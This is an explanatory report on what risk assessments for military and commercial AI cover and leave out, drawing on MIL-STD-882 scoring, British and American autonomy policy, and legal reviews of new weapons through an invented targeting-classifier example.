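# What risk assessments in military and commercial AI development cover and leave out

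## What a risk assessment is and what its scope decides

A risk assessment is a procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with something that could do harm. Assessors list the possible harms, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and give the result to someone who can approve, change or stop the plan. Engineers developed the numerical form of risk assessment largely for nuclear power stations. Armed forces now apply versions of it to AI systems such as software that proposes targets and drones that steer themselves, and companies apply other versions to chatbots and the models behind them.

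Every risk assessment has a scope, which is the set of harms, causes, users and stages of a system's life that the assessors agree to consider. They usually settle it before anyone has estimated a probability, sometimes in a single definition, and that decision can matter more than all the estimates that follow.

### Three questions and a sum

The usual starting point is *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), by Kaplan and Garrick, two engineers who worked on nuclear safety. The paper reduced risk analysis to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? What are the consequences if it happens? Each answer to the first question is a scenario s, with a probability p and damage x. The paper defines risk as the complete table of these triplets (s, p, x).

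People often compress that table into one number, the expected harm. They multiply each probability by its severity and add up the rows:

expected harm = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as expected loss summed over the scenarios. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of a single death both come out as one expected death, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. They preferred a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. Their objection is sound, but the sum is still useful for showing the effect of an omission. A scenario missing from the table adds nothing to the total, which is arithmetically the same as giving it a probability of zero, even if all the assessors think it likely.

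Take an invented system with three ways of killing people. None of these figures describes anything real.

| Scenario (invented) | Probability per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system malfunctions | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
| An operator misuses it | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Its owner releases it too early | 0.02 | 50 | 1.0 |
| All three | | | 1.6 |

An assessment that covers only malfunction reports 0.1 of the 1.6 expected deaths a year, or about 6%, even if its estimate of malfunction is perfect. It also leaves out the worst case, because its curve stops at 10 deaths although there is a 2% chance each year of 50. The scope influences how the safety budget is spent. Eliminating malfunction would lower the total to 1.5, while halving the chance of an early release would lower it to 1.1.

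The omission can also decide whether the system passes. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) cites this figure as an example of a threshold for public risk. If the invented system exposes 10,000 people, the full table gives 1.6 deaths a year, which is above Starr's limit, while the malfunction row alone gives a tenth of the limit.

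When a risk assessment uses numbers, a reader can at least ask which rows are missing. Many assessments have no numbers. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, notes that qualitative assessments generally end in adjectives, such as a "small" risk, and adjectives can't be added up, so leaving out a row doesn't visibly change the result.

### Scenarios nobody thought of, and scenarios somebody excluded

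Kaplan and Garrick knew that lists of scenarios are incomplete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government analysis of nuclear accidents, had argued that the real list is infinite, so no finite analysis deserves trust. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the alternatives to building reactors also carry unlisted risks, so incompleteness alone can't settle the choice. They also said analysts could add a final row, "other", for everything they have not thought of, and estimate its probability from the one piece of evidence always available, that nothing in that row has happened yet.

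Ten years without an unlisted event barely help to distinguish a rate of one such event per 100 years from one per 1,000 years. If the events arrive at a steady average rate, the chance of ten quiet years is about 90% at the higher rate and about 99% at the lower one. A thousand quiet years would distinguish the two, since their chance is about 37% at the lower rate and well under 0.01% at the higher one. Nuclear analysts can pool experience from many similar plants, but a new AI model may have only months of use behind it and no close equivalent whose record analysts could use.

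The "other" row is for events that nobody foresaw, so it does not cover operator misuse or early release, which are familiar events that an assessor has chosen to exclude. Both have already happened, so the assessor cannot justify excluding them by arguing that they have not happened yet.

Decades later, in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) named incompleteness as the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis. He did not blame the mathematics, and said that analysts know how to do fuller assessments but "we just choose not to do them", too often because the regulations don't require it. The things he would want to know about a nuclear plant included land contamination, health effects beyond the site, and the risk of sabotage and terrorist attack.

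### Five choices that fix a scope

The scope of a risk assessment first decides which kinds of harm count. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard for safety engineering on US military equipment, measures severity by deaths, injuries, illness, damage to property or the environment, and financial loss. Under the European Union's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a "serious incident" can also be a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. If software wrongly marked thousands of people as suspects but injured none of them, the harm might count as serious under the Act, but it has no obvious place on the American list. Puscas notes in *AI and International Security* that guidelines typically define risk according to the concerns of the body writing them. Her own report, for the UN's disarmament research institute,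 counts tension between states as a harm.

Assessors then choose which causes of harm to include. Puscas distinguishes unintended failures, deliberate attacks on an AI system, and problems that arise when people trust a machine too much or too little. The American standard is built around the "mishap", an event that causes *unintentional* death, injury, damage or loss. This definition clearly covers unintended failures, but deliberate attacks fit it awkwardly, if at all.

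The scope of a risk assessment also decides which users it considers. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 specialists in openly available AI models. The scope included careless users and malicious users of low ability, but excluded skilled, determined attackers. Ability was a criterion partly because intent is hard to judge and can change.

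The Department of Defense asks for hazard analysis throughout a system's life, from design through testing and use to disposal. The EU's AI Act ties many of its terms to when a product reaches the market or enters service. Testing in real-world conditions does not count as either if the tester meets certain requirements. A duty that begins at market entry can therefore miss harm done earlier.

The remaining choice is whose harm counts. François and colleagues illustrate this with cars. A safety standard can protect only the driver, extend to small children and disabled passengers, or extend further to pedestrians. A bigger car that appeals to its buyers may be worse for everyone else on the road.

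The 2012 text of the American military standard already instructed engineers to consider effects on the public. The Department of Defense amended it in September 2023, and *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes the changes. The new text defines civilian harm as death, injury and damage to civilian objects from military operations, and lists measures against it among the requirements a programme should identify. This brought the effects of ordinary combat use into a document mostly about accidents. The plan behind the amendment called for features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch.

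Including people in a risk assessment's scope does not guarantee that anyone will examine the risks to them. According to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026), the Pentagon's wider programme on civilian harm had shrunk from a little under 200 staff to around two dozen by the time the United States began attacking Iran. In April 2026 a senior official proposed rebuilding it with 70. Those staff worked on operations rather than engineering standards, but risk assessments also need funding for people to do the work.

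### Three things that "misuse" can mean

The word "misuse" causes a lot of confusion in scopes because people apply it to three different kinds of conduct. A legitimate operator can make an error, like a tired analyst who approves whatever the software suggests. An outsider can act with malice, by breaking into a system or opening an account to commit fraud. The owner can also put its own system to wrongful use, for example if a police force bought a tool for finding missing children and then used it to follow protesters.

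The remedies barely overlap. Training and a clearer screen help the tired analyst but do nothing about the fraudster. Security measures stop some fraudsters. Neither restrains the owner, who controls both, so a check on the owner has to come from a court, a regulator, or a supplier willing to enforce its contract.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for use that departs from a system's intended purpose but that a developer could predict from ordinary human behaviour. The term covers operator error well and can extend to misuse by some outsiders. It covers misuse by owners less well, because the European Commission's text lets the provider define the intended purpose. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A police force that uses a tool to follow protesters against the provider's instructions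 is misusing it, but if the instructions describe following protesters, the same conduct is intended use, even if other rules forbid it.

The invented table has a row for operator misuse only. Adding malicious outsiders and a wrongful owner would push the total above 1.6.

### Release, and release that should not have happened

Release means making a system available to users outside the team that built it. The military term is fielding, which the American standard defines as placing a system into operational use with units. EU law distinguishes "placing on the market", which is the first supply of a system or model in the Union, from "putting into service", which covers first use by a customer or the provider itself.

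A release is misguided if, when the system was released, somebody knew or could have found out that it was not ready, even if it later works well. A later failure does not make a release misguided if no reasonable trial would have exposed the cause.

Risk assessments easily miss what François and colleagues call "inappropriate deployments" because the software works as it always did and users follow the instructions, so nothing looks like a fault or an abuse. They hold both builder and user responsible. They count such deployments among the overlooked sources of many of today's most pressing AI risks, and their examples of premature use include faulty translation at borders and invented passages in medical transcripts. But they left functional failures from premature deployment for further research.

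### Who assesses and who accepts

In a US military programme, the programme manager runs the assessment with the contractor that builds the equipment. The manager is a government official who also answers for cost, schedule and performance. *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) describes a reorganisation announced in November 2025 under which programme managers report directly to a "portfolio acquisition executive". Before the programme exposes anyone to a known hazard, a designated authority, who may not be the manager, must accept the risk. At the two highest levels of risk, a representative of the future users must also formally agree.

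In an AI company, staff usually run the tests and executives decide, under a framework that the company wrote. The customer who uses the system (the "deployer", in EU terms) may assess it again. In both the military and companies, the decision stays inside an institution that wants the system.

Khlaaf and Myers West object to this in corporate AI development. Drawing on Starr, they hold that in a democracy technologists should only measure risk, while elected representatives and regulators should decide how much of it to tolerate. They argue that AI developers now make that decision too. Governments have not agreed on a threshold, as Khlaaf and Myers West themselves complain, so a company could answer that somebody had to choose one. That explains how companies came to make the decision, but it is a weak reason to let them keep making it.

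Whoever decides whether to accept a risk also weighs cost and benefit. Kaplan and Garrick argued that a risk is acceptable only as part of the best available mix of cost, benefit and risk. If an assessment counts every benefit the system might bring its owner but only the risk of malfunction, its scope biases the comparison in the system's favor.

### How narrow a scope should be

There are decent reasons to keep a scope narrow. Testers can measure malfunction by running the software ten thousand times and counting the failures, but no such test can measure how often an owner will abuse it. A narrow assessment is also more likely to be finished, and it makes clear who is responsible for what, so that an engineer does not have to sign off on a general's conduct. The Department of Defense states that it does not intend to make safety staff responsible for hazards that belong to other disciplines,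 but it tells the disciplines to coordinate because a fix for one can create a hazard for another.

However, the risks that are easiest to measure are not necessarily the largest. In the invented table, the row with the best data would be the smallest. A rough estimate is also more useful than a blank. If the estimate for early release were wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure would be between 0.5 and 2 expected deaths, and even 0.5 is five times the figure for malfunction. The exclusions are not random either, because the rows that are hardest to quantify tend to concern the judgment of the people who commission the assessment, who have a motive to leave them blank.

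Much therefore depends on whether someone else assesses the remaining risks, and whether the person who decides sees all the assessments together. Lawyers, testers and security staff can each assess part of a long list. But if the engineers leave the question of early release to management, and management takes the engineers' approval as proof that the system is ready, then nobody assesses early release, the largest risk in the table.

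## How military safety engineering scores hazards

American military engineers score hazards under MIL-STD-882, the Department of Defense's system safety standard, which was first issued in July 1969, according to Document Center's *MIL-STD-882*. The current edition, 882E, dates from 2012, and GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the 2023 amendment as its latest version. By October 2024, a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in 882E and was considering a new edition, according to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024). The U.S. Air Force (2026) still relied on 882E in a rule dated 1 May.

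### From a hazard to a signature

The programme manager and the contractor follow eight steps. They write down their approach, list the hazards, score each one, list possible remedies, apply some of them, check that the remedies work, ask an authorised official to accept the remaining risk, and keep the hazard list up to date until the equipment is disposed of. They record everything in a log that the government and the contractor can both read.

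A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, as a fuel leak could lead to a fire. Engineers look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the intended use, the surroundings and the skills of the users. They put each hazard in one of four severity categories. "Catastrophic" covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. "Marginal" covers at least one lost working day or a loss of at least $100,000, and anything less is "negligible". Because a single death is enough for the top category, a fault that could kill one person gets the same severity as a fault that could kill a thousand.

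The next step is to rate the hazard's probability. The compulsory part of the standard describes the levels in words, such as "likely to occur often in the life of an item" for the highest, and an optional appendix gives example figures. The matrix below combines probability with severity.

| Probability of the mishap (example figures) | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
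| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that engineers have removed altogether. No amount of training or warning can earn a hazard that label.

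The Department of Defense ranks ways of dealing with hazards by how well they work. Engineers should first try to design the hazard out, then change the design to make an accident less likely or less severe, then add devices that interrupt the accident, then add warnings. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone when an accident could be catastrophic or critical. An order that analysts check every target the software suggests is a procedure, so it is among the weakest safeguards in this ranking.

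The level of the remaining risk determines who has to accept it. *MIL-STD-882E* (Rodriguez, 2012) assigned acceptance of High risks to the service's acquisition executive, Serious risks to a program executive office, and Medium and Low risks to the program manager. Those titles predate the reorganisation announced in November 2025.

The matrix determines which official must sign off on a risk, but not whether the official should. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the proper authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The standard sets no probability of death above which a system can't be fielded, so a sufficiently senior official could accept the risk of a catastrophic mishap that engineers expect to happen often.

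The arrangement still has strengths. The official has to sign before trials as well as before fielding. Rodriguez explains that the 2012 edition dropped the concept of "residual mishap risk" partly because the concept encouraged engineers to treat hazards as closed and stop trying to reduce them. According to slides from the NDIA, a defence industry association, an acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, operating environment and set of operating limits. This condition is demanding for AI, because if a supplier updates a model every few weeks, each update is arguably a new configuration that needs a new acceptance.

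### A targeting classifier on the matrix

Suppose an armed force buys a classifier, software that labels vehicles in drone video as military or civilian. A wrong label could get someone killed, so the severity is catastrophic. Engineers estimate that this will happen once in every 10,000 vehicles the software assesses (an invented figure). That rate lies between one in a million and one in a thousand, so the probability is "remote". Catastrophic and remote together make a Serious risk, which in 2012 would have gone to the program executive office.

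If the software assesses 10,000 vehicles a month, the estimated rate means about one death a month. A true rate of one in a million would mean about one death every eight years, and a rate just under one in a thousand would mean nearly ten deaths a month. All three rates are classed as "remote" and scored as Serious. A tenfold improvement on the estimate would prevent nine in ten of the expected deaths without changing the score. The engineers would need a rate below one in a million to lower the score to Medium, and demonstrating that would take millions of trials.

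The score also depends on the unit of exposure. The optional appendix lets engineers count mishaps per missile fired, per flight hour or per year of service, among other units, and counting per vehicle assessed fits that list. But counted per month, the chance of at least one death is about 63%, which is "frequent" and makes the risk High. The compulsory wording also supports a High rating, because software that kills someone about once a month is surely likely to do so often during its life. "Serious" is therefore right only if the programme counts per vehicle assessed. The department requires each programme to write down its numerical definitions, so a reader can at least see which unit it chose.

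Local rules can also change a hazard's rating. Under a May 2026 Air Force rule, a Serious risk on the standard software scale counts as High at the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test centre.

### How the standard handles software

The Department of Defense does not let engineers score software on severity and probability alone. It considers the probability that a single software function will fail "difficult at best" to determine, and it does not allow engineers to base that probability on historical data. Engineers know from experience how often a given kind of bolt breaks, but new software has no such record. They therefore assess how much control the software has over dangerous equipment. They combine this assessment with the severity category to decide how much analysis and testing the software needs, which the standard calls the "level of rigor".

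This is what the combination requires when a failure could kill someone.

| What the software does | Control category | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Acts with no chance for anyone or anything to step in safely | 1, autonomous | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| Acts but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 2, semi-autonomous | The same |
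| Needs someone to complete the command, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups | 3, redundant fault tolerant | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
| Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator has to act to avoid a mishap | 4, influential | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| Has no bearing on safety | 5, no safety impact | None |

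Category 3 assumes several independent safeguards, so an officer's approval of every strike is not enough to justify that category if the officer sees only the software's label and the same blurred video. In that case category 2 fits better, and the programme must analyse the code as well as the design. A programme that called the classifier "influential" would avoid both analyses. The amount of scrutiny thus depends on the programme's own judgment of how well officers check the software, which it makes early on, before anyone has watched them use the system.

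If a programme skips the tasks for the most critical software, the department sensibly requires engineers to record that software's contribution to risk as High. The manager must then choose, in writing, between paying for the work and seeking formal acceptance of a High risk. The rule thus treats an unknown risk as high, whereas the invented sum in the previous section counted a blank row as zero.

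The tasks suit programs that people write line by line. Most of a trained classifier's behaviour comes from numerical weights learned from data, and reading the code around them reveals little about which vehicles it will misidentify, so assessors have to rely more on testing. Some military safety staff are trying to adapt. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presents work by the safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command, in the context of a need to field new capabilities quickly with limited resources.

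### Whose death is a mishap

The definition of a mishap needs the word "unintentional" because weapons exist to kill and destroy. Without it, every successful missile strike would count as a catastrophic mishap. But the word also means that engineers have to score wrongful deaths only when they are unintentional.

Suppose a classifier labels a farmer's truck as military, an officer approves the strike, and the missile kills the farmer. The death is better read as a mishap than as an intentional killing, because the officer meant to kill a soldier and killed a farmer by accident when the software malfunctioned. One could argue that the death was intentional because the officer meant to kill whoever was in the truck, but Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons supports the first reading. It calls for safety standards that reduce the risk of "unintended engagements", according to DeLuca and Vega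 (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*.

Suppose an intelligence officer puts the wrong man on a target list. The software correctly finds him, and an aircraft kills him. Every component worked as designed, and the commander intended to kill this man. Somebody could stretch "unintentional" to cover the case, since nobody meant to kill an innocent person, but an engineer looking for hazards in the software would find no fault to record. The engineer might never see the list if it came from another office.

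If a commander knowingly uses the system to kill protected civilians, the deaths are intentional on any reading, so they are not mishaps and get no score. The hazard search covers what users know and can do, so it includes operator confusion, but it does not cover what users might choose to do.

The definition of a mishap has one exception for planned events, which covers environmental harm. Rodriguez explains that the drafters included this harm so that environmental specialists could use the same scoring method. Pollution of a river from a planned army exercise therefore counts as a mishap, but the death of a man wrongly placed on a target list probably doesn't if he is killed in a planned strike. The exception shows that drafters can extend the method to intended acts with unwanted results.

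The 2023 amendment defines civilian harm without requiring that it be unintentional, and includes, as far as practicable, harm to the essential services on which civilians depend. But the changes that Hales lists do not alter the definition of a mishap or the matrix. A wrongful but deliberate strike therefore still has no cell in the matrix, and no official has to accept the risk of one under this procedure.

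Military lawyers would say that such strikes are their responsibility and that safety engineers aren't qualified to predict war crimes. That division of work is fair if someone on the legal side does estimate the risk. An engineer could still help without judging anyone's motives, for instance by scoring the hazard that a system will act on a list nobody has checked recently. That hazard is a matter of design, so scoring it ought to fit the standard's preference for design remedies over procedures.

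### The British rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence has a separate policy for military AI, JSP 936, which it describes as the main framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. The first part, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, was published in 2024. The policy adds an ethical risk assessment to existing safety engineering.

Project teams must identify everyone the system affects, and the ministry's examples include the targets of military action. A British assessor therefore has to consider the group that includes the wrongly listed man. Teams must assess the effect on each group, including psychological harm and discrimination, neither of which has a column on the American matrix. The policy distinguishes harmful effects from intended military effects, which brings back some of the ambiguity of "unintentional". Even so, a force that uses a system to attack should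 show that the benefit of using AI outweighs the wider damage.

Teams rate each use of AI by likelihood and impact. As in the American system, higher risks need more senior approval. Those rated "critical", the top rating, go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers, while those with the two lowest ratings can be approved within the organisation that runs the project. However, British teams assume when rating a risk that the safeguards are in place and working as intended. The NDIA slides give a stricter rule for American fielding, which requires officials to accept the risk at its actual level on the day, whether or not all the planned safeguards are ready. If the main safeguard is an officer's approval and officers approve nearly everything, the British method will understate the risk.

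The British rules are stricter about when to stop. If severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risk is present, the team must halt development or use until it can manage the risk. An operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must come out of service until the right people have reviewed it. The American standard requires a new score and a new formal acceptance for a newly discovered hazard, but no automatic halt.

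The policy's effect in practice is harder to judge. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, every major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. But the ministry described the 2024 text as in many ways an "ideal end state", allowed teams to tailor requirements they could not meet, and accepted that ethical risks might need to be weighed against operational effectiveness. The foreword mentions "misuse", and the policy requires clear human responsibility for every agreed use, but neither obliges an assessor to estimate how likely a commander is to use the system unlawfully.

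### Nuclear thresholds and the meaning of "safety"

Neither country sets a maximum acceptable risk of death for military AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that somebody should, and they cite the nuclear industry as a precedent. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the atomic bomb before turning to civilian reactors, proposed an upper limit of one death per 10,000 people a year, based on the risks people already accept in everyday life. He also proposed a far lower target for designers, about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. Khlaaf and Myers West give this target both as one in 100 million per person per year and as 0.1 deaths per million people per year, which is ten times higher.

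A limit of this kind would constrain the generals and companies that now decide for themselves, but it could still permit the invented classifier, which kills about 12 people a year. In a region of a million inhabitants, that is 0.12 deaths per 10,000 people, well below Starr's limit of 1. The software would exceed the limit only if fewer than 120,000 people lived under the drones. Starr also had in mind a public that gets electricity in return for the risk, whereas these civilians may get nothing from the software.

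MIL-STD-882 has thresholds between risk levels, which determine how a hazard is ranked, but none sets a maximum acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West therefore overstate the history when they write that the standard "defines thresholds for acceptable risk" and present AI developers as abandoning a settled military practice. They also report that Starr thought military organisations lean too heavily towards protecting the institution rather than the individual.

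Khlaaf and Myers West's second complaint is that AI developers redefine safety terms, which they call "safety revisionism". In safety engineering, a system is safe if it doesn't harm people or its surroundings when used in a particular setting. They argue that AI developers use "safety" to mean that a model follows its makers' intentions, or that it lacks certain dangerous abilities. In computer security, "red-teaming" is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and repel intruders, but in AI it usually means prompting a model until it produces something harmful. A company may also promise that its model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the phrase or giving a probability.

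Khlaaf and Myers West worry that an official will approve a system because it is described in familiar terms, even though it has met none of the requirements those terms normally imply. Their main example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence. They say the task force tested what models could do, whereas established practice would have started from a specific military use, and that a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" replaced it. This is good evidence that the Pentagon chose a different method, but not that anyone was hurt or misled as a result.

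Developers can reasonably reply that nobody can state the failure rate of a general-purpose model, because the rate depends on the task, the user and what counts as failure. The same model may write a birthday poem and summarise intercepted messages. The Department of Defense acknowledges a similar problem when it refuses to base software failure rates on historical data.

For military purposes, though, the reply mostly supports the opposing argument. Khlaaf and Myers West agree that nobody can assess a model in the abstract, comparing this to certifying a "generic" vehicle without knowing whether it will fly. They conclude that assessors must start from the use, which a military buyer can usually name. If the use is "label vehicles in drone video over this region", testers can count errors, and the British policy already requires teams to define the operating context and set performance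 targets for it. The reply is stronger for a company that offers a chatbot to the public, because the chatbot has thousands of uses and no list would be complete. Even then, the company could publish failure rates for the few uses where errors are most dangerous and tell customers that it has not assessed the others.

A second dispute is over whether to judge AI against what it replaces. The Ministry of Defence allows that when AI replaces people or older software, performing at least as well overall may be an appropriate target. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a measure because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They have a point, since a classifier that is more accurate on average than human analysts might mislabel every ambulance of one model. But a commander choosing between analysts and software needs to know which will kill fewer civilians. A comparison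 that also reports the worst clusters of errors would answer both concerns.

A return to traditional safety engineering would do little to improve assessments of misuse. Khlaaf and Myers West treat misuse as an old problem, familiar from nuclear proliferation and cybercrime, and separate from the hazards that safety engineers analyse. Their remedy would give the Pentagon a better estimate of how often the classifier mistakes a farmer for a soldier, but not of how often a commander would send the aircraft after the farmer on purpose.

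## Legal and policy reviews of new weapons, and their record

Safety engineers leave unlawful strikes to military lawyers, and some armed forces have lawyers examine new weapons before anyone uses them. But these lawyers decide only whether a weapon is lawful when used as intended, not how likely people are to use it unlawfully. The United States has added a review for autonomous weapons, in which senior officials consider testing, training and human control as well as law. The public knows almost nothing about how often this additional review has happened or what it has stopped.

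### What a weapons lawyer decides

The international duty to review weapons comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that added to the protections of the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The treaty sets no procedure, so each state chooses its own reviewers and decides what documents they need.

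More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but most counts from the past decade found about twenty states or fewer that were known to hold regular reviews. Others may hold them without saying so, since Article 36 doesn't require states to publish the results. Even if the true number were three times as high, most members would still not hold regular reviews.

The United States never ratified the Protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its own weapons since 1974. The office that wants the weapon sends the lawyers a description of it and of its intended use and effects. In the Army, the Judge Advocate General, the service's most senior uniformed lawyer, makes the decision. The reviewers check whether a treaty bans that type of weapon, such as the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. They also check whether its intended use would cause needless suffering,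 and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that troops cannot aim it at a military target.

These tests suit a bullet better than a classifier. No treaty bans the invented software that labels vehicles in drone video as military or civilian, and it wounds nobody by itself, so the lawyer's remaining question is whether it can tell a military target from a civilian one. It may do so very well in open desert, where the only large vehicles are tanks, but little better than chance in a city where fighters and civilians drive the same pickup trucks. The classifier's lawfulness might therefore differ between the two places, while a rifle's hardly would, so the lawyer needs error rates for each setting and has to state which settings the approval covers. A software update can make that approval out of date, as it can an engineer's acceptance of risk.

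### Normal use

The International Committee of the Red Cross's official 1987 commentary on the Protocol bases the review on the weapon's normal use, as the state anticipates it at the time of the review. The diplomats who drafted the article recorded that a state need not foresee or analyse every possible misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon unlawfully.

This limit makes sense for a rifle. A soldier can shoot prisoners with any rifle, and if lawyers counted such misuse against the weapon, no weapon would pass and the review could not distinguish rifles from poison gas. Militaries deal with that misuse through orders, training and courts martial.

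However, the drafters excused states from foreseeing every misuse, not from foreseeing likely ones. Suppose that trials of the classifier show officers approving nearly everything it flags within a few seconds. The manual may describe a careful check by an officer as part of normal use, but anyone who watched the trials would expect officers to approve flags with little scrutiny. A lawyer who reviews only the system described in the manual would miss how it will actually be used. The drafters also referred to "expected" use, which is a reasonable basis for looking at practice as well as the manual. This is difficult because the lawyer works from a file that the programme office compiled, often before any ordinary unit has used the system.

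Misuse by the weapon's owner is even harder to include in a review. The people who define normal use work for the armed force buying the weapon, and they are unlikely to write that their own commanders may use it against protected civilians. The EU's "intended purpose" has the same weakness when the provider writes it.

### The American rules on autonomy

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The current public version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (2023), applies to design, buying, testing and use. It classes a weapon system as autonomous if the system, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. Weapons that an operator supervises and can stop still count as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

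The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a specific group of targets. A missile sent against a tank column that an officer has picked out is semi-autonomous, because the column is a specific group. A drone sent to find and destroy any tank of a given model is autonomous, even though an officer chose the model, because a model doesn't count as a specific group.

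The line also depends on how the service intends to use the weapon. A drone that can choose its own targets could count as semi-autonomous if the service doesn't intend to use it that way. Combatant commanders, who run American operations in each region, must get approval before they use or modify a weapon beyond its exempt role, so a change of plan in wartime is supposed to trigger a review. The category is still open to dispute, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

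American policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects news reports on both points. The policy requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment can be a decision about when, where and why to launch the weapon, and a 2018 American government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term. Yet in June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the Pentagon's directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is misleading, because the published text allows an operator to activate a weapon and never see its target. Allies use similarly flexible terms. Britain's phrase is "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's is "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The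 Cove, an Australian Army website.

### Two approvals and the tests between them

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon that needs the senior review, first before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

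Before development, officials check that the design lets commanders exercise judgment and that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commanders intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator. The officials also check that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to people and things that are not targets, that there are plans for realistic testing, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

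Plans are no longer enough when a weapon is about to be fielded. Officials must verify that tests have assessed it in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unwanted behaviour. Operators must have training that explains what the weapon can and can't do, the legal review must be complete, and there must be monitoring to detect changes in the surroundings, the data or the way people use the weapon. Monitoring would catch some misuse that a legal review misses, if someone actually watches for it.

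A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. A working group of officials from across the department can advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only if the organisation that owns it asks.

The testing rules apply to more weapons than the approval rules do, because they also cover semi-autonomous weapons. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and test the weapon against an enemy who adapts. After initial operational testing, they must check that later changes haven't degraded critical safety features. If an update gives the weapon a new operating state, they must test that state too. A weapon that learns in use could therefore need testing for as long as it is in service.

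None of the rules sets a threshold that a weapon must meet to pass. The U.S. Department of Defense lists "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" as a goal for its research office. For now, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and officials decide what is acceptable, much as they do when they formally accept the risk of a hazard.

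The directive lists more causes of "failure" than a safety engineer might, including human error, a confusing screen, a coding mistake, jamming, decoys, an enemy cyber-attack and sabotage in the supply chain. The list covers mistakes and attacks by outsiders, but not deliberate misuse by the weapon's owner. An "unintended engagement" is force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war and their own orders allow. The man whom an intelligence officer wrongly put on a target list was the intended target, so his death is not clearly an unintended engagement. Commanders must obey the law of war when they use these weapons, but the senior officials don't have to estimate how often commanders will break it.

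### What the reviews leave out

The U.S. Department of Defense directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, unexploded ordnance, or any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. Some other weapons must meet its testing rules but are exempt from the senior approvals. The table shows how the directive treats some typical systems.

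| System | Testing rules apply | Senior approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds | Yes | Yes, unless waived |
| Missile that homes in on a target an operator selected | Yes | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down a salvo of missiles under an operator's supervision | Yes | No |
| Supervised gun that protects a deployed robot from enemy equipment | Yes | No |
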